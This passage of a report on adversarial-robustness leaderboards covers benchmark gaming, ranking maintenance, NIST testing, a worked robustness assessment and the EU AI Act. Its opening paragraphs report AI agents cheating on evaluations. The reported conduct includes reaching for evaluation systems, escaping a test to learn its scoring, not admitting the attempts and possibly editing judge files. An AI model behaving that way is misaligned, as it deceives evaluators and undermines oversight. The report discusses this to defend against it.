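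In one case, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents which had broken out of an OpenAI test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

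Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts. AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with people who read the transcripts of every capability evaluation it publishes. It has no evidence that undetected cheating affected those results, but it warns that this review slows its work and may become less effective as models improve.

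These were tests of ability, in which cheating makes a model look more capable. In a robustness test, the same behaviour could lower the recorded attack success rate, for example if the agent changed the file that a judge reads. The practical defence is to keep the scoring program, the answers and the logs on a computer that the agent can't reach. Code from human entrants needs the same separation. An attack program that runs in the same process as AttackBench's pass counter might be able to call the model without the calls being counted.

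### What the countermeasures cost

| Countermeasure | What it helps with | What it misses | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test items | Tuning to known items | Tuning to a known attack | Outsiders can't check the items or the scoring |
| Submission limits | Lucky scores | Private trials on public tests, extra accounts | Operators must know who is behind each entry |
| Independent reruns | False reports, substituted products | Tuning to the same test | Entrants must give the operators access |
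| Mandatory publication | Selective disclosure | Trials the operators never see | Companies reveal unreleased versions |
| Rotating tests | Tuning to items, and to attacks if those change too | Interference with the scoring | The current test stays secret until it is retired |

Hiding the test has the most serious drawback. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts any organisation that hides part of its evaluation pipeline as a private evaluator, and readers have to trust such an organisation because they can't check its work. Outsiders often find the mistakes in a benchmark. Bounite and Iklassov could trace changed verdicts to the order of a tool list only because Agent Security Bench had published its code and cases. On a hidden benchmark, the same fault could have gone unnoticed and favoured some models for years.

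Test prompts are also hard to keep secret when the models are hosted. To test one, the ranking's operators have to send their prompts to the company that runs it, and Singh and colleagues point out that a company serving its own model can collect every prompt it receives. Unless the provider has agreed not to keep the prompts, the operators should assume that they are no longer secret after their first use.

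Submission limits are easy to impose and reduce the effect of luck. On a 1,000-item test, allowing five entries instead of 100 lowers the expected gain due to chance from 4.0 points to 1.8. Kaggle relies mainly on such limits, which work there because it withholds the answers. When the test is public, entrants can score their attempts privately, so a limit would only keep the maintainers from seeing the failed ones.

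RobustBench runs the attacks itself, which protects against false reports. But rerunning them on the same photographs doesn't remove a lucky score, because the same model will usually get the same ones right again. The maintainers need new items to remove it. In the example with 100 equal models, the leader's 54% should fall to about 50% on 1,000 new items, a large enough drop to notice.

Mandatory publication is the only measure in the table that gives readers more information about the entrants. A reader who knows that a company tested 27 versions can discount its best score accordingly. On a ranking with a public test, companies would avoid the requirement by testing elsewhere and entering only once. Chatbot Arena has more power to enforce it, because nobody else can easily supply its visitors' votes.

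Rotation has the advantage that the operators can publish each set of items and attacks when they retire it, so outsiders can still find mistakes, though only afterwards. But someone has to keep producing new tests, and scores from different rounds are harder to compare.

A ranking of defences could reasonably use a public test that anyone can run and inspect, followed by a smaller confirmation test for entries near the top. The confirmation test should use new items and at least one attack that the entrants haven't seen, and the maintainers should publish it after using it. This would be far less burdensome than keeping the whole benchmark secret. Developers could still debug their models, but they would gain less by tuning to the public attacks.

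### Different incentives for attackers and defenders

A ranking of defences is easier to game than a ranking of attacks, even if the developers of both are equally honest, because others can verify the successful attacks that benefit an attack's inventor but not the failed attacks that benefit a defence's developer.

The inventor of an attack can still cheat by using more computation than the rules permit. On AttackBench, an entrant could run a randomised attack 100 times and report the smallest change found for each photograph. Every adversarial example would be genuine, but the attack would have used 200,000 passes per photograph instead of the permitted 2,000. The maintainers can catch this by rerunning the attack on a small random sample of photographs. If the entrant had improved the results for 5% of the photographs in this way, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including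 at least one of them. Inventors also gain if their rivals' attacks run with poor settings, so whoever submits a new attack shouldn't configure the old ones.

The people who know most about a defended model have the least reason to break it. Outsiders made all the large corrections on RobustBench. They may be able to publish a paper on breaking a famous defence, but they have little to gain from testing the model ranked 40th.

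The maintainers could change this by paying whoever lowers a score or crediting them in a second list. Jain and colleagues' competition went further and ranked attackers and defenders against each other, so each side had a reason to expose the other's weaknesses. A team could also game these rewards by entering a defence with a flaw it already knows about, then collecting the credit for breaking it from another account. Maintainers would have to verify identities, and could pay only for breaking defences that had already withstood the standard attacks.

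## Keeping results comparable and the ranking maintained over years

In August 2020, a few months after introducing AutoAttack, Croce and Hein replaced two of its four attacks with versions that aim at particular wrong labels. Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *AutoAttack* that the new versions are faster, more accurate and better suited to data sets with many classes. AutoAttack scores from the spring and autumn of 2020 therefore come from different versions of the test.

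Most updates to a ranking make new results harder to compare with old ones. A new attack, judge or data set can change old scores and even the order of old entries, and a provider may alter the model itself. If the maintainers change nothing, the scores stay comparable but measure robustness only against attacks from years ago. To keep the results both comparable and current, they need to run the old test alongside the new one.

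### A score that falls from 60% to 52%

Suppose a model has a robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 photographs in a ranking's January release and 52% in its July release. In between, the maintainers added an attack and the developer uploaded a new version of the model. To find out which change cost the eight points, the maintainers run the old and new sets of attacks on the old and new versions of the model. The new attacks leave the new model with 52%, and the other three results show why:

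| Old attacks on old model, rerun | New attacks on old model | Old attacks on new model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | The test got stronger |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | The model got weaker |
| 60% | 55% | 57% | Both, by five and three points |
| 52% | 52% | 52% | Something else changed |

The maintainers should rerun the first column even though they already have a figure for it from January. If the rerun gives 52%, neither the attacks nor the model can be responsible for the difference, and the maintainers should check the software libraries, the image preparation and the scoring code. Croce and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with ImageNet, where different versions of two standard libraries changed the same model's ordinary accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of 5,000 photographs.

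The two effects don't always add up as neatly as in the third row. If the new attacks lowered the old model's score to 54%, they would take six points off the old model but only five off the new one (57% to 52%). Publishing all four figures is better than dividing the fall between the two effects.

Chance has almost no effect on such a comparison because the photographs are the same each time. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation of the robust accuracy was below 0.02 points. Even a half-point difference on an unchanged model under unchanged attacks therefore needs an explanation.

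Results for individual photographs can also reveal mistakes. If the ranking counts a photograph as broken once any attack has broken it, adding attacks can never raise a model's score. If a photograph goes from broken to unbroken and the model hasn't changed, there is a mistake somewhere.

### A procedure for each release

1. *Freeze the old release.* Publish a dated copy of the table, with the result for every test item, the attack code, the judge and the exact library versions.

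2. *Rerun a fixed reference set.* Choose perhaps ten models, from undefended to very robust, and keep copies of them. Before changing anything, run the old attacks on them and check that the results match the last release.

3. *Run the old and new tests side by side.* Do this on the reference set, changing one thing at a time, and publish how far each change moved the scores.

4. *Rescore the old entries.* Every model in the new table should have faced the new test.

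5. *Log corrections.* State the date, the mistake, the affected entries and their scores before and after.

6. *Leave withdrawn results visible.* Mark them as withdrawn and give the reason. Otherwise a developer could erase a bad result by withdrawing it, and anyone who had cited it couldn't find out what happened.

The reference set is especially useful for rankings of hosted language models, because providers may withdraw those models. Maintainers can still rerun the test on open-weight reference models to check whether it has changed.

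Rescoring takes by far the most computing. In Croce and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one GPU for a medium-sized CIFAR-10 model. At that rate, the 99 models on the main CIFAR-10 list would take about 1,200 hours, or 50 days, on the same GPU. Maintainers who don't have that much computing time should rescore the reference set and the leading entries, and keep the others in a separate table instead of sorting old and new scores together. RobustBench's maintainers also couldn't rescore entries marked unverified, because they don't have the weights.

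RobustBench already keeps results partly comparable over time, because its AutoAttack column stays nearly constant whatever later tests find. A model by Yair Carmon and others was fifth on the old AutoAttack list with 59.53%, and it is 35th with the same score on the list of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. Since its score hasn't changed, its fall in rank is due to better models. The maintainers have promised to adopt a new standard attack if one consistently beats AutoAttack on many models with a similar amount of computation, and they should keep the old column if they do.

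RobustBench's record on corrections is good but incomplete. The May 2022 mistake affected a test with ordinary image faults such as fog and blur. The code resized and cropped photographs that were already the right size, and fixing it swapped first and second place. The project's notes list the month, the cause, the effect on the order and a link to the discussion. However, the website's repository has no published releases, so a reader who wants the list as it stood in April 2022 has to search the change history.

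Some newer rankings are better documented. Android Developers (2026), Google's site for app programmers, has a dated log for its Android Bench ranking of language models and an archive page for retired models such as Claude Opus 4.5. The log records the benchmark's move to a different software framework in July 2026. A change like that can shift scores without any new model or task, so it is a good time to rerun the reference set.

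A version number alone doesn't make scores comparable. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, calls its set of jailbreak techniques version 1.0 and promises to keep the ranking current. It scores each model by the cost of using FAR.AI's toolkit to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A better toolkit would lower this cost even if the model hadn't changed, and a cut in the provider's prices might too. FAR.AI could separate these causes by rerunning the version 1.0 toolkit at each release and reporting the number of attempts as well as the cost.

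### What became of earlier lists

RobustML relied on volunteers to test defences and didn't require a standard attack on each entry first. The volunteers tested too few entries, so readers couldn't tell a strong defence from one that nobody had tested.

The AutoAttack list had a more orderly end. Croce and Hein helped to launch RobustBench in October 2020 and updated it alongside the AutoAttack list for most of a year. In September 2021, they marked their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists as no longer maintained and linked to the new site. They left no such notice on their list for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its ten entries date from 2020 or earlier, and RobustBench has no MNIST list to replace it, so a visitor could easily take it for the current state of the art.

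RobustBench has lasted since 2020 on very little money. Croce and colleagues' maintenance plan relies on free hosting for the website and code, GPUs that their research groups already had, and $2 a month to store 24 gigabytes of models. The maintainers' time is scarcer than money. According to a record of the RobustBench repository from about August 2025, the last change was made around March that year, and questions and requests took an average of two months to resolve. The newest papers on the CIFAR-10 list are from 2024.

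The same record shows ten batches of changes over the year, so the project wasn't abandoned. But a reader in late 2026 can't tell whether the leading 73.71% is still unbeaten or someone has beaten it without submitting the model. The maintainers could settle this by searching for new results twice a year and printing the date of the last search above each list.

Old releases can also stop working. According to the project's notes, version 1.0 of the software may fail to download the models automatically, and users should use the latest code instead. A snapshot therefore needs its own copy of the models rather than a link, which may break.

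Papers with Code was far larger than any of these lists and disappeared faster. It connected machine-learning papers to their code and data and ranked the best results on each benchmark. According to Coursera, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started it in 2018, Facebook bought it in December 2019, and the company, by then called Meta, closed it on July 24, 2025. The next day, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced a partnership with Meta to replace it.

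Users weren't prepared for the loss of Papers with Code. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud asked what would happen to the data sets the site had described, and could find no announcement from either side explaining it. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* records that the live rankings were gone, along with the interface that other programs used to read them. CodeSOTA has an interest in the story because it wants to take the site's place, but its *Papers with Code · API Reference* (2026) also directs readers to the last public copy of the data, which is still on GitHub, though nobody updates it.

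In June 2026, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face wrote that he was reviving the site with AI agents that read papers and build the rankings. He was still checking the results himself. The agents may solve the problem of missing entries, but the site would depend on one person to catch their errors.

Third-party copies can mislead readers even while the original is still online. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page includes only three models from the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10. It leaves out the top three, puts the fourth-placed model first, and dates all its entries to 2026, although the models are from 2021 and 2023.

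### NIST's face-recognition tests

NIST has kept a public ranking going for much longer. Its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) page, dated December 2016, describes tests that run continuously and accept one submission from each developer every four months. The programme was still publishing new results in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

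Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs it does not release. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) sets out the steps for one of the tests. A developer signs an agreement, adapts the software to a published interface, runs it through a validation package, encrypts it and sends NIST a link. Entry is free and open to developers from any country. Because every entry uses the same interface, NIST can run them all the same way.

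NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test MORPH* (2018), which covers software for spotting photographs that blend two faces, rules out anonymous entries. NIST publishes the results under each developer's name, so entrants can't hide a poor result. Another NIST agreement requires a company that uses its results to state that NIST does not endorse any product and to give the address of the programme's page, where readers of an advertisement can look up the full results.

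Companies put up with these rules because the ranking helps them sell. According to Biometric Update, many public and private customers expect a NIST evaluation, and some explicitly require one.

NIST's funding is steadier than a university project's, but it isn't guaranteed. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reports that the tests stopped in August 2025. They resumed in September, after just over a month. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions*, which covered their return, noted that developers had submitted some of the best image-quality programs several years earlier, so old entries were still in the comparison. NIST then suspended the tests again and stopped processing submissions because Congress had failed to agree on a budget, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of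 Washington funding stalemate*. New results were appearing again by January 2026, whereas the live rankings of Papers with Code never came back.

### What attack researchers can't copy from NIST

Attack researchers can keep their test attacks hidden, as NIST does with its face photographs, but they would still have to replace the attacks regularly. The photographs stay useful for years because the people in them aren't trying to defeat the software, whereas hidden attacks become outdated even if nobody leaks them, because real attackers move on to better ones.

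NIST can also test a program without looking inside it, but the strongest attacks on image classifiers need the model's weights and gradients, which a company may refuse to hand over.

The four-month limit suits finished products, and a ranking could reasonably apply it to defences. If the limit also applied to attacks, a known weakness might stay off the list for months, so maintainers should accept attacks at any time.

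Companies also lack a commercial incentive to take part. Few customers ask for models that are ranked on RobustBench, so a company whose model does badly can choose not to submit it.

NIST has had trouble with the part of its work closest to attack research, its tests of software that detects presentation attacks. In these attacks, someone tries to fool a face-recognition camera, for instance with a printed photograph or a mask. NIST put the tests on hold until it could obtain more data, according to Biometric Update.

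Attack researchers can still adopt much of the programme, including its dated reports, published interface, named entrants and the rule that results must link to the full list.

### Scoring benchmarks for longevity

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to measure how far people can rely on a benchmark when making real decisions. They reviewed 26 language model benchmarks and collected 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users and 196 measures that reduce the risk. They used these to build BenchRisk, which scores each benchmark from 0 to 100 on comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity.

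The researchers estimated a severity between 0 and 1 for each failure, and each failure starts with a likelihood of 1. The risk is the severity multiplied by the likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for reducing it. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. The effects of separate measures multiply, so two that each halve the likelihood leave a quarter of it. For each of the five qualities, a score of 100 means the benchmark has removed all the known risk.

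Most of the benchmarks scored very low on longevity, with 20 of the 26 at 11 or less and six of those at 0. Collections of harmful prompts also scored low, with 5 for Anthropic's red-teaming prompts and 4 for AIRBench. The two highest scores were 75 for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and 52 for the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI. The public version of ARC-AGI scored 9. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores to the goals of academic researchers, who are expected to publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

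There is little evidence that these scores predict how long a benchmark lasts. McGregor and colleagues found seven benchmarks with enough history to check. Models improved most slowly on the private ARC-AGI test between 2019 and mid-2024, which fits its high score, but the researchers say that seven benchmarks are far too few. Even that test became less useful over time, and its creators suspect that entrants had overfitted to it after about 10,000 evaluations in four years of competitions.

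The scores also depend on judgement. When five of the researchers independently assessed one benchmark, BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures and split three to two on 46. The published scores are probably more reliable than this suggests, because two reviewers discussed each benchmark until they agreed. In future, though, McGregor and colleagues plan to accept statements from a benchmark's developers without asking for evidence, which would give the developers an easy way to raise their scores.

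The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest. They mark three benchmarks that team members helped create, and one of these, AILuminate, has the highest average score. The list of failures also began as a record of problems with an earlier version of AILuminate, and its team had worked to fix those problems. This doesn't make the list wrong, but we should expect AILuminate to score well against criteria that were developed alongside it.

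BenchRisk covers only language models, so it has no score for RobustBench. RobustBench would probably score poorly on longevity, because anyone can download the photographs and run AutoAttack without limit. Yet it has outlasted several rivals and kept its scores comparable. The longevity problems McGregor and colleagues discuss mostly concern what developers can see and how often they can run the test. Someone choosing a ranking to rely on for five years should also ask who maintains it, whether old releases are available and what happens to old scores when the test changes.

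### Money, disputes and successors

A ranking's maintainers may be judging their own work, or taking money from the companies they rank. RobustBench's funders include the German research ministry, the US National Science Foundation and research offices of the US Army and Navy, and none of these is an obvious competitor on the list. But members of the team built at least eight of the 76 models on the downloadable CIFAR-10 list, the highest ranked 22nd. Readers can check these scores by downloading the models and running AutoAttack themselves.

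Disclosure lets readers know where to look for bias, and independent reruns can find it without covering the whole list. Suppose five of 99 scores are wrong. If an outside group reruns ten entries chosen at random, it has a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. If it does this every year with a fresh sample, the chance rises to about 80% after three years. Each round would take about five days on one GPU. A ranking that charges entrants should pay for these reruns, publish who paid and how much, and let the outside group choose any entry.

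FAR.AI's ranking would be harder to check in this way because FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks. That is sensible for attacks that could help someone build a weapon, but most outsiders can't repeat the full test as a result. FAR.AI could give the complete set of attacks to one trusted evaluator and ask it to publish whether it gets the same scores.

The maintainers of a ranking should set rules for disputes before the first one arises. RobustBench has a standard form for reporting a lower robust accuracy. Fuller rules would also set a deadline for the maintainers to check the challenger's altered images, and require them to mark the entry as disputed in the meantime. If the model belongs to one of the maintainers, someone outside the team should decide.

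The maintainers should also agree on a successor while they are still active. Croce and Hein could move their lists smoothly because they belonged to both teams and ran the old and new sites in parallel. Papers with Code had a single owner that could close it at any time, and only the data already copied elsewhere survived. RobustBench's code is on GitHub, where anyone can copy it, but the team stores the models in its own Google Drive account. A second copy of the models in a university archive would cost very little and would let another group rerun the old tests if the account closed.

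## Using a public ranking to verify one's own system

A company deciding whether to deploy a model usually won't find that exact model on a public ranking, but it can still use a ranking to choose attacks for its own test.

In a hypothetical gas company, installers photograph every pipe joint they fit, and an image classifier labels each photograph "sound" or "faulty". If the label is "sound", the company runs a pressure test and turns on the gas. Some installers would doctor a photograph to avoid redoing a bad joint.

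### State the threat model and the pass mark

The attacker is an installer who edits a photograph before uploading it, to get a faulty joint labelled "sound". Staff look at a sample of the photographs, so the edits have to be hard to see. The company limits the change in each pixel value to 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet. Installers don't have the model's weights, but the company assumes they do because weights can leak.

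The company also has to state how it measures the size of an attacker's change to an image. Scionis and colleagues tested an ImageNet model that kept 45.3% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Its accuracy was 4.8% when the attacker could change the whole image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3, which is also a standard limit.

The company next sets the pass mark. It expects about 20 doctored photographs a year, and its engineers are willing to rely on the pressure test to catch up to five of them, so the classifier must still label at least 75% of faulty joints as faulty under attack. A draft standard on neural-network robustness from ISO/IEC (2025), two international standards bodies, requires organisations to set such thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing. Otherwise the company could look at the scores first and choose a pass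 mark that its preferred design meets.

Design A is a robust ImageNet model from RobustBench that the company has retrained on photographs of joints. Design B puts the same network behind a filter that rounds pixel values to fewer levels, in the hope of erasing an attacker's changes. The test set is 1,000 new photographs of faulty joints, because nobody has a reason to attack a photograph of a sound joint.

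### Check what the ranking covers

The original model's RobustBench score doesn't apply to either design, because retraining changed the weights. AttackBench's ImageNet list is more useful because it ranks attacks by the largest single change on photographs of a similar size, but it leaves two gaps.

One is the filter, because every attack on the list relies on gradients and rounding hides them.

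The other is that the classifier has only two classes. The top attack, APGDt, uses an error measure that needs the third-highest class score, which doesn't exist here. The ready-made combinations of attacks from Scionis and colleagues have the same problem. In their smallest combination for this measure of change, 2,400 of the 4,000 queries go to an attack that needs a third class.

The engineers save a snapshot of the list and note the version of every attack program they install.

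### Choose the attacks and check the code

The engineers choose three attacks that search in different ways. APGD keeps the change to the input within a fixed limit, while FMN tightens its limit after each success and loosens it after each failure. PDPGD keeps adjusting the balance between keeping the change small and fooling the model. All three ranked near the top of an AttackBench list for this measure of change. The engineers also add Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

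They then run each gradient-based attack on a model with a known result. Scionis and colleagues measured 27.7% robust accuracy for an ImageNet model by Eric Wong and others, using AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 photographs. On a different random sample of that size, a good attack should come within about four points of that figure. APGD gives 29% and FMN gives 30%, but PDPGD gives 44%. The installed version of PDPGD stops after 50 steps, and with more steps it gives 29%.

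Cinà and colleagues had this kind of mistake in mind when they warned against using off-the-shelf attack code without validating it, especially where safety or regulation is involved. The engineers also run the other acceptance checks before continuing.

### Test at several budgets

For design B, the engineers run the gradient-based attacks on the network alone and then pass the altered photographs through the filter. They run Square Attack on the whole system. A photograph counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

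| Largest change per pixel value | Design A still answers "faulty" | Design B still answers "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| 2/255 | 89.1% | 91.2% |
| 4/255 | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| 8/255 | 52.4% | 71.5% |
| 64/255 | 0% | 31.0% |

Both designs pass at 4/255, and B is almost six points ahead. A company that stopped here would deploy B.

The other rows are worth the extra computing. Both designs fail at 8/255, so the result depends on staff noticing changes larger than 4/255, which the company should test. The bottom row casts doubt on B's results. Attacks on B still fail on 31% of the photographs at 64/255, a quarter of the whole range from dark to bright, so they probably aren't working properly.

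### Commission adaptive testing

The company hires an outside team for ten working days and gives it the weights and all the code, including the filter. The team replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when it calculates gradients, then checks every altered photograph on the real system.

| At 4/255 | Four standard attacks | After adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 80.3% | 79.0% |
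| Design B | 86.1% | 70.8% |

B now misses the pass mark, so the company drops it. The company keeps A, which still meets the mark. Sampling error on 1,000 photographs is about 2.5 points either way, which leaves A above 75% even at the low end.

The 79.0% is still an upper bound, but the outside team had full access and lowered A's score by only 1.3 points. This is better evidence of robustness than the standard attacks alone could give.

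### A question the ranking can't settle

It would be easier for an installer to wrap tape around a bad joint before photographing it, or to upload a photograph of somebody else's good joint, than to edit pixels.

The engineers put tape on 50 faulty joints and photograph them. Design A classifies 28 (56%) as faulty, which is well below the pass mark even allowing for a sampling error of about 14 points. This result couldn't have been predicted from AttackBench or RobustBench because both test only small digital changes, so a higher place on either list wouldn't help the company decide what to do about tape.

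The company decides not to let A approve joints by itself. An inspector will look at every photograph, and A will put the most likely faults at the top of the queue. Cullen and colleagues similarly argue for treating certificates as one part of an organisation's security, alongside its rules, automatic screening and human operators.

### Word the finding

The company's report should let a reader see what the testers did and when. For example:

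> Between November 9 and 27, 2026, we tested design A on 1,000 photographs of faulty joints, allowing changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. We found no successful attack on 790 of them. The model was wrong on 50 without any change and on another 160 after an attack. We used APGD, FMN, PDPGD and Square Attack (versions and query budgets attached), and an outside team spent ten working days on attacks designed for this model. In a separate trial, tape over the joint fooled the model in 22 of 50 cases. We did not test substituted photographs.

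"Verified robust" would be shorter, but it would leave out the 210 failures and appear to cover attacks that nobody tried.

The ISO/IEC draft allows a narrower use of "robust". If the failure rate is below the threshold, the system counts as robust "along that property". The company could therefore call A robust to changes of up to 4/255 under the stated test. I expect sales brochures would leave out "under the stated test", so "no successful attack found" is safer. The draft also states that statistical methods of this kind are not sound, meaning they can't guarantee the absence of failures.

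### Decide when to test again

The same draft bases the frequency of retesting on risk. It requires organisations to keep collecting data from real use and to apply the original thresholds to that data. It also recommends a check whenever a network moves to different hardware or arithmetic.

The gas company schedules its next test for six months ahead, but will test sooner if it retrains the network, changes the upload app or moves the model to new hardware. Suppose that in February it wants to run A on installers' phones, using less precise arithmetic. The engineers repeat the full test on the same 1,000 photographs and get 74.2%, so the company keeps the model on its server.

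The company should also retest when a strong new attack appears in the ranking, but it doesn't need to repeat the full test each time. Design A is 40 photographs above the pass mark. If a new attack could break at least 40 of the 790 unbroken photographs, a trial on 60 of them chosen at random would have a 96% chance of breaking at least one. The engineers run the full test only if the trial breaks a photograph.

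### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act does not set out any of these steps word for word. Article 15, as published by the European Commission, does not specify a pass mark or a benchmark.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act also divides robustness differently from the way machine-learning researchers do. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backups as one way of achieving this. Paragraph 5 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks by people trying to alter a system's behaviour, and it names adversarial examples among these attacks. So most of what a robustness ranking measures falls under the Act's cybersecurity rules. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) aims to connect the legal terms with the research,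 partly to help the people who write standards and benchmarks.

The wording of a finding also matters legally, because providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system as well.

The amendment that postponed these duties took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the late arrival of standards among its reasons for the delay.

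Annex III covers safety components in the supply of gas. Under the amended definition, a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A classifier that is meant to detect faulty joints therefore probably qualifies, in which case the earlier date applies.

Two other parts of the amendment matter to a company in this position:

- A system already lawfully on the market before the cut-off can stay there without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This could discourage repairs. If retesting exposes a weakness and the fix counts as a significant change, the company has to comply in full.
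- A high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting certain conditions in that law. The accuracy and robustness requirements still apply.

### The supporting standards

Companies will mostly look to European standards for the details. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The two most relevant standards here are unfinished.

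The cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is further along. The draft, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, went out for formal comment in May 2026, and publication is listed for January 12, 2027. Its sections on choosing relevant attacks, what the attacker knows, acceptance criteria and the events that call for new tests resemble the gas company's steps. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify it in the documentation. The draft doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

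Work on the robustness standard has almost started over. A draft covering both accuracy and robustness finished a comment period in January 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's page, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). The two subjects now have separate projects, and the German standards body's page for the robustness part, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists a start date of August 4, 2026. That is less than 16 months before the first legal duties apply. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers a non-binding robustness guide, but the guide refers readers to the old combined draft.

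The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, which Europe adopted as a technical report. ISO/IEC (2023) published Part 2, on proofs and other formal methods, as a full standard. Part 3, on statistical methods, is the draft with the rules on thresholds and retesting. It was still a draft in February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026). A company can use Parts 2 and 3 to plan its tests now, but following them doesn't by itself show compliance with the AI Act.

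### Should the rules name a ranking?

Regulators could require companies to pass the current version of a live ranking, pass a fixed version, or follow a procedure and choose the attacks themselves. Researchers and standards writers have made similar choices. Cinà and colleagues favour a continuously updated list, while Scionis and colleagues fixed their pool of models. The European cybersecurity draft lets providers justify their own measures. None of them proposed that the law name a ranking, but their arguments also apply to regulation.

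A live ranking keeps the requirement current but reduces legal certainty. Suppose the law required 75% on the latest version, and someone added an attack in March that lowered design A to 72%. The gas company would be in breach from that day without having changed anything. The ranking's maintainers, perhaps a few academics with no legal mandate, would in effect be writing the law. A six-month grace period would soften this, but it wouldn't help if the ranking closed, as Papers with Code did.

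With a fixed version, the company knows exactly what it has to pass. But A would still pass in 2030 even if everyone knew by then how to reduce it to 40%, and developers would have years to tune their models to the test. Regulators could name a newer version from time to time, though the history of the robustness standard doesn't suggest they would do it quickly.

A procedure might require three highly ranked attacks of different kinds, chosen from a list no more than six months old, and an outside adaptive test lasting at least ten working days. This procedure would stay current without new legislation. But two competent teams could get 79% and 73% for the same model, so a company can't be sure in advance that it will pass. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by accepting a completed assessment until the next date or event that requires retesting.

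The procedure seems the best of the three, provided that each company records the snapshot it used. Regulators could also add a fixed test as a minimum, such as a dated release of AutoAttack, and rely on the procedure for the rest. Standards already distinguish dated references, which mean only that edition, from undated ones, which mean the latest. The fixed test shouldn't be the only requirement, because Design B scored 86.1% against the standard attacks and failed only when somebody studied the filter.
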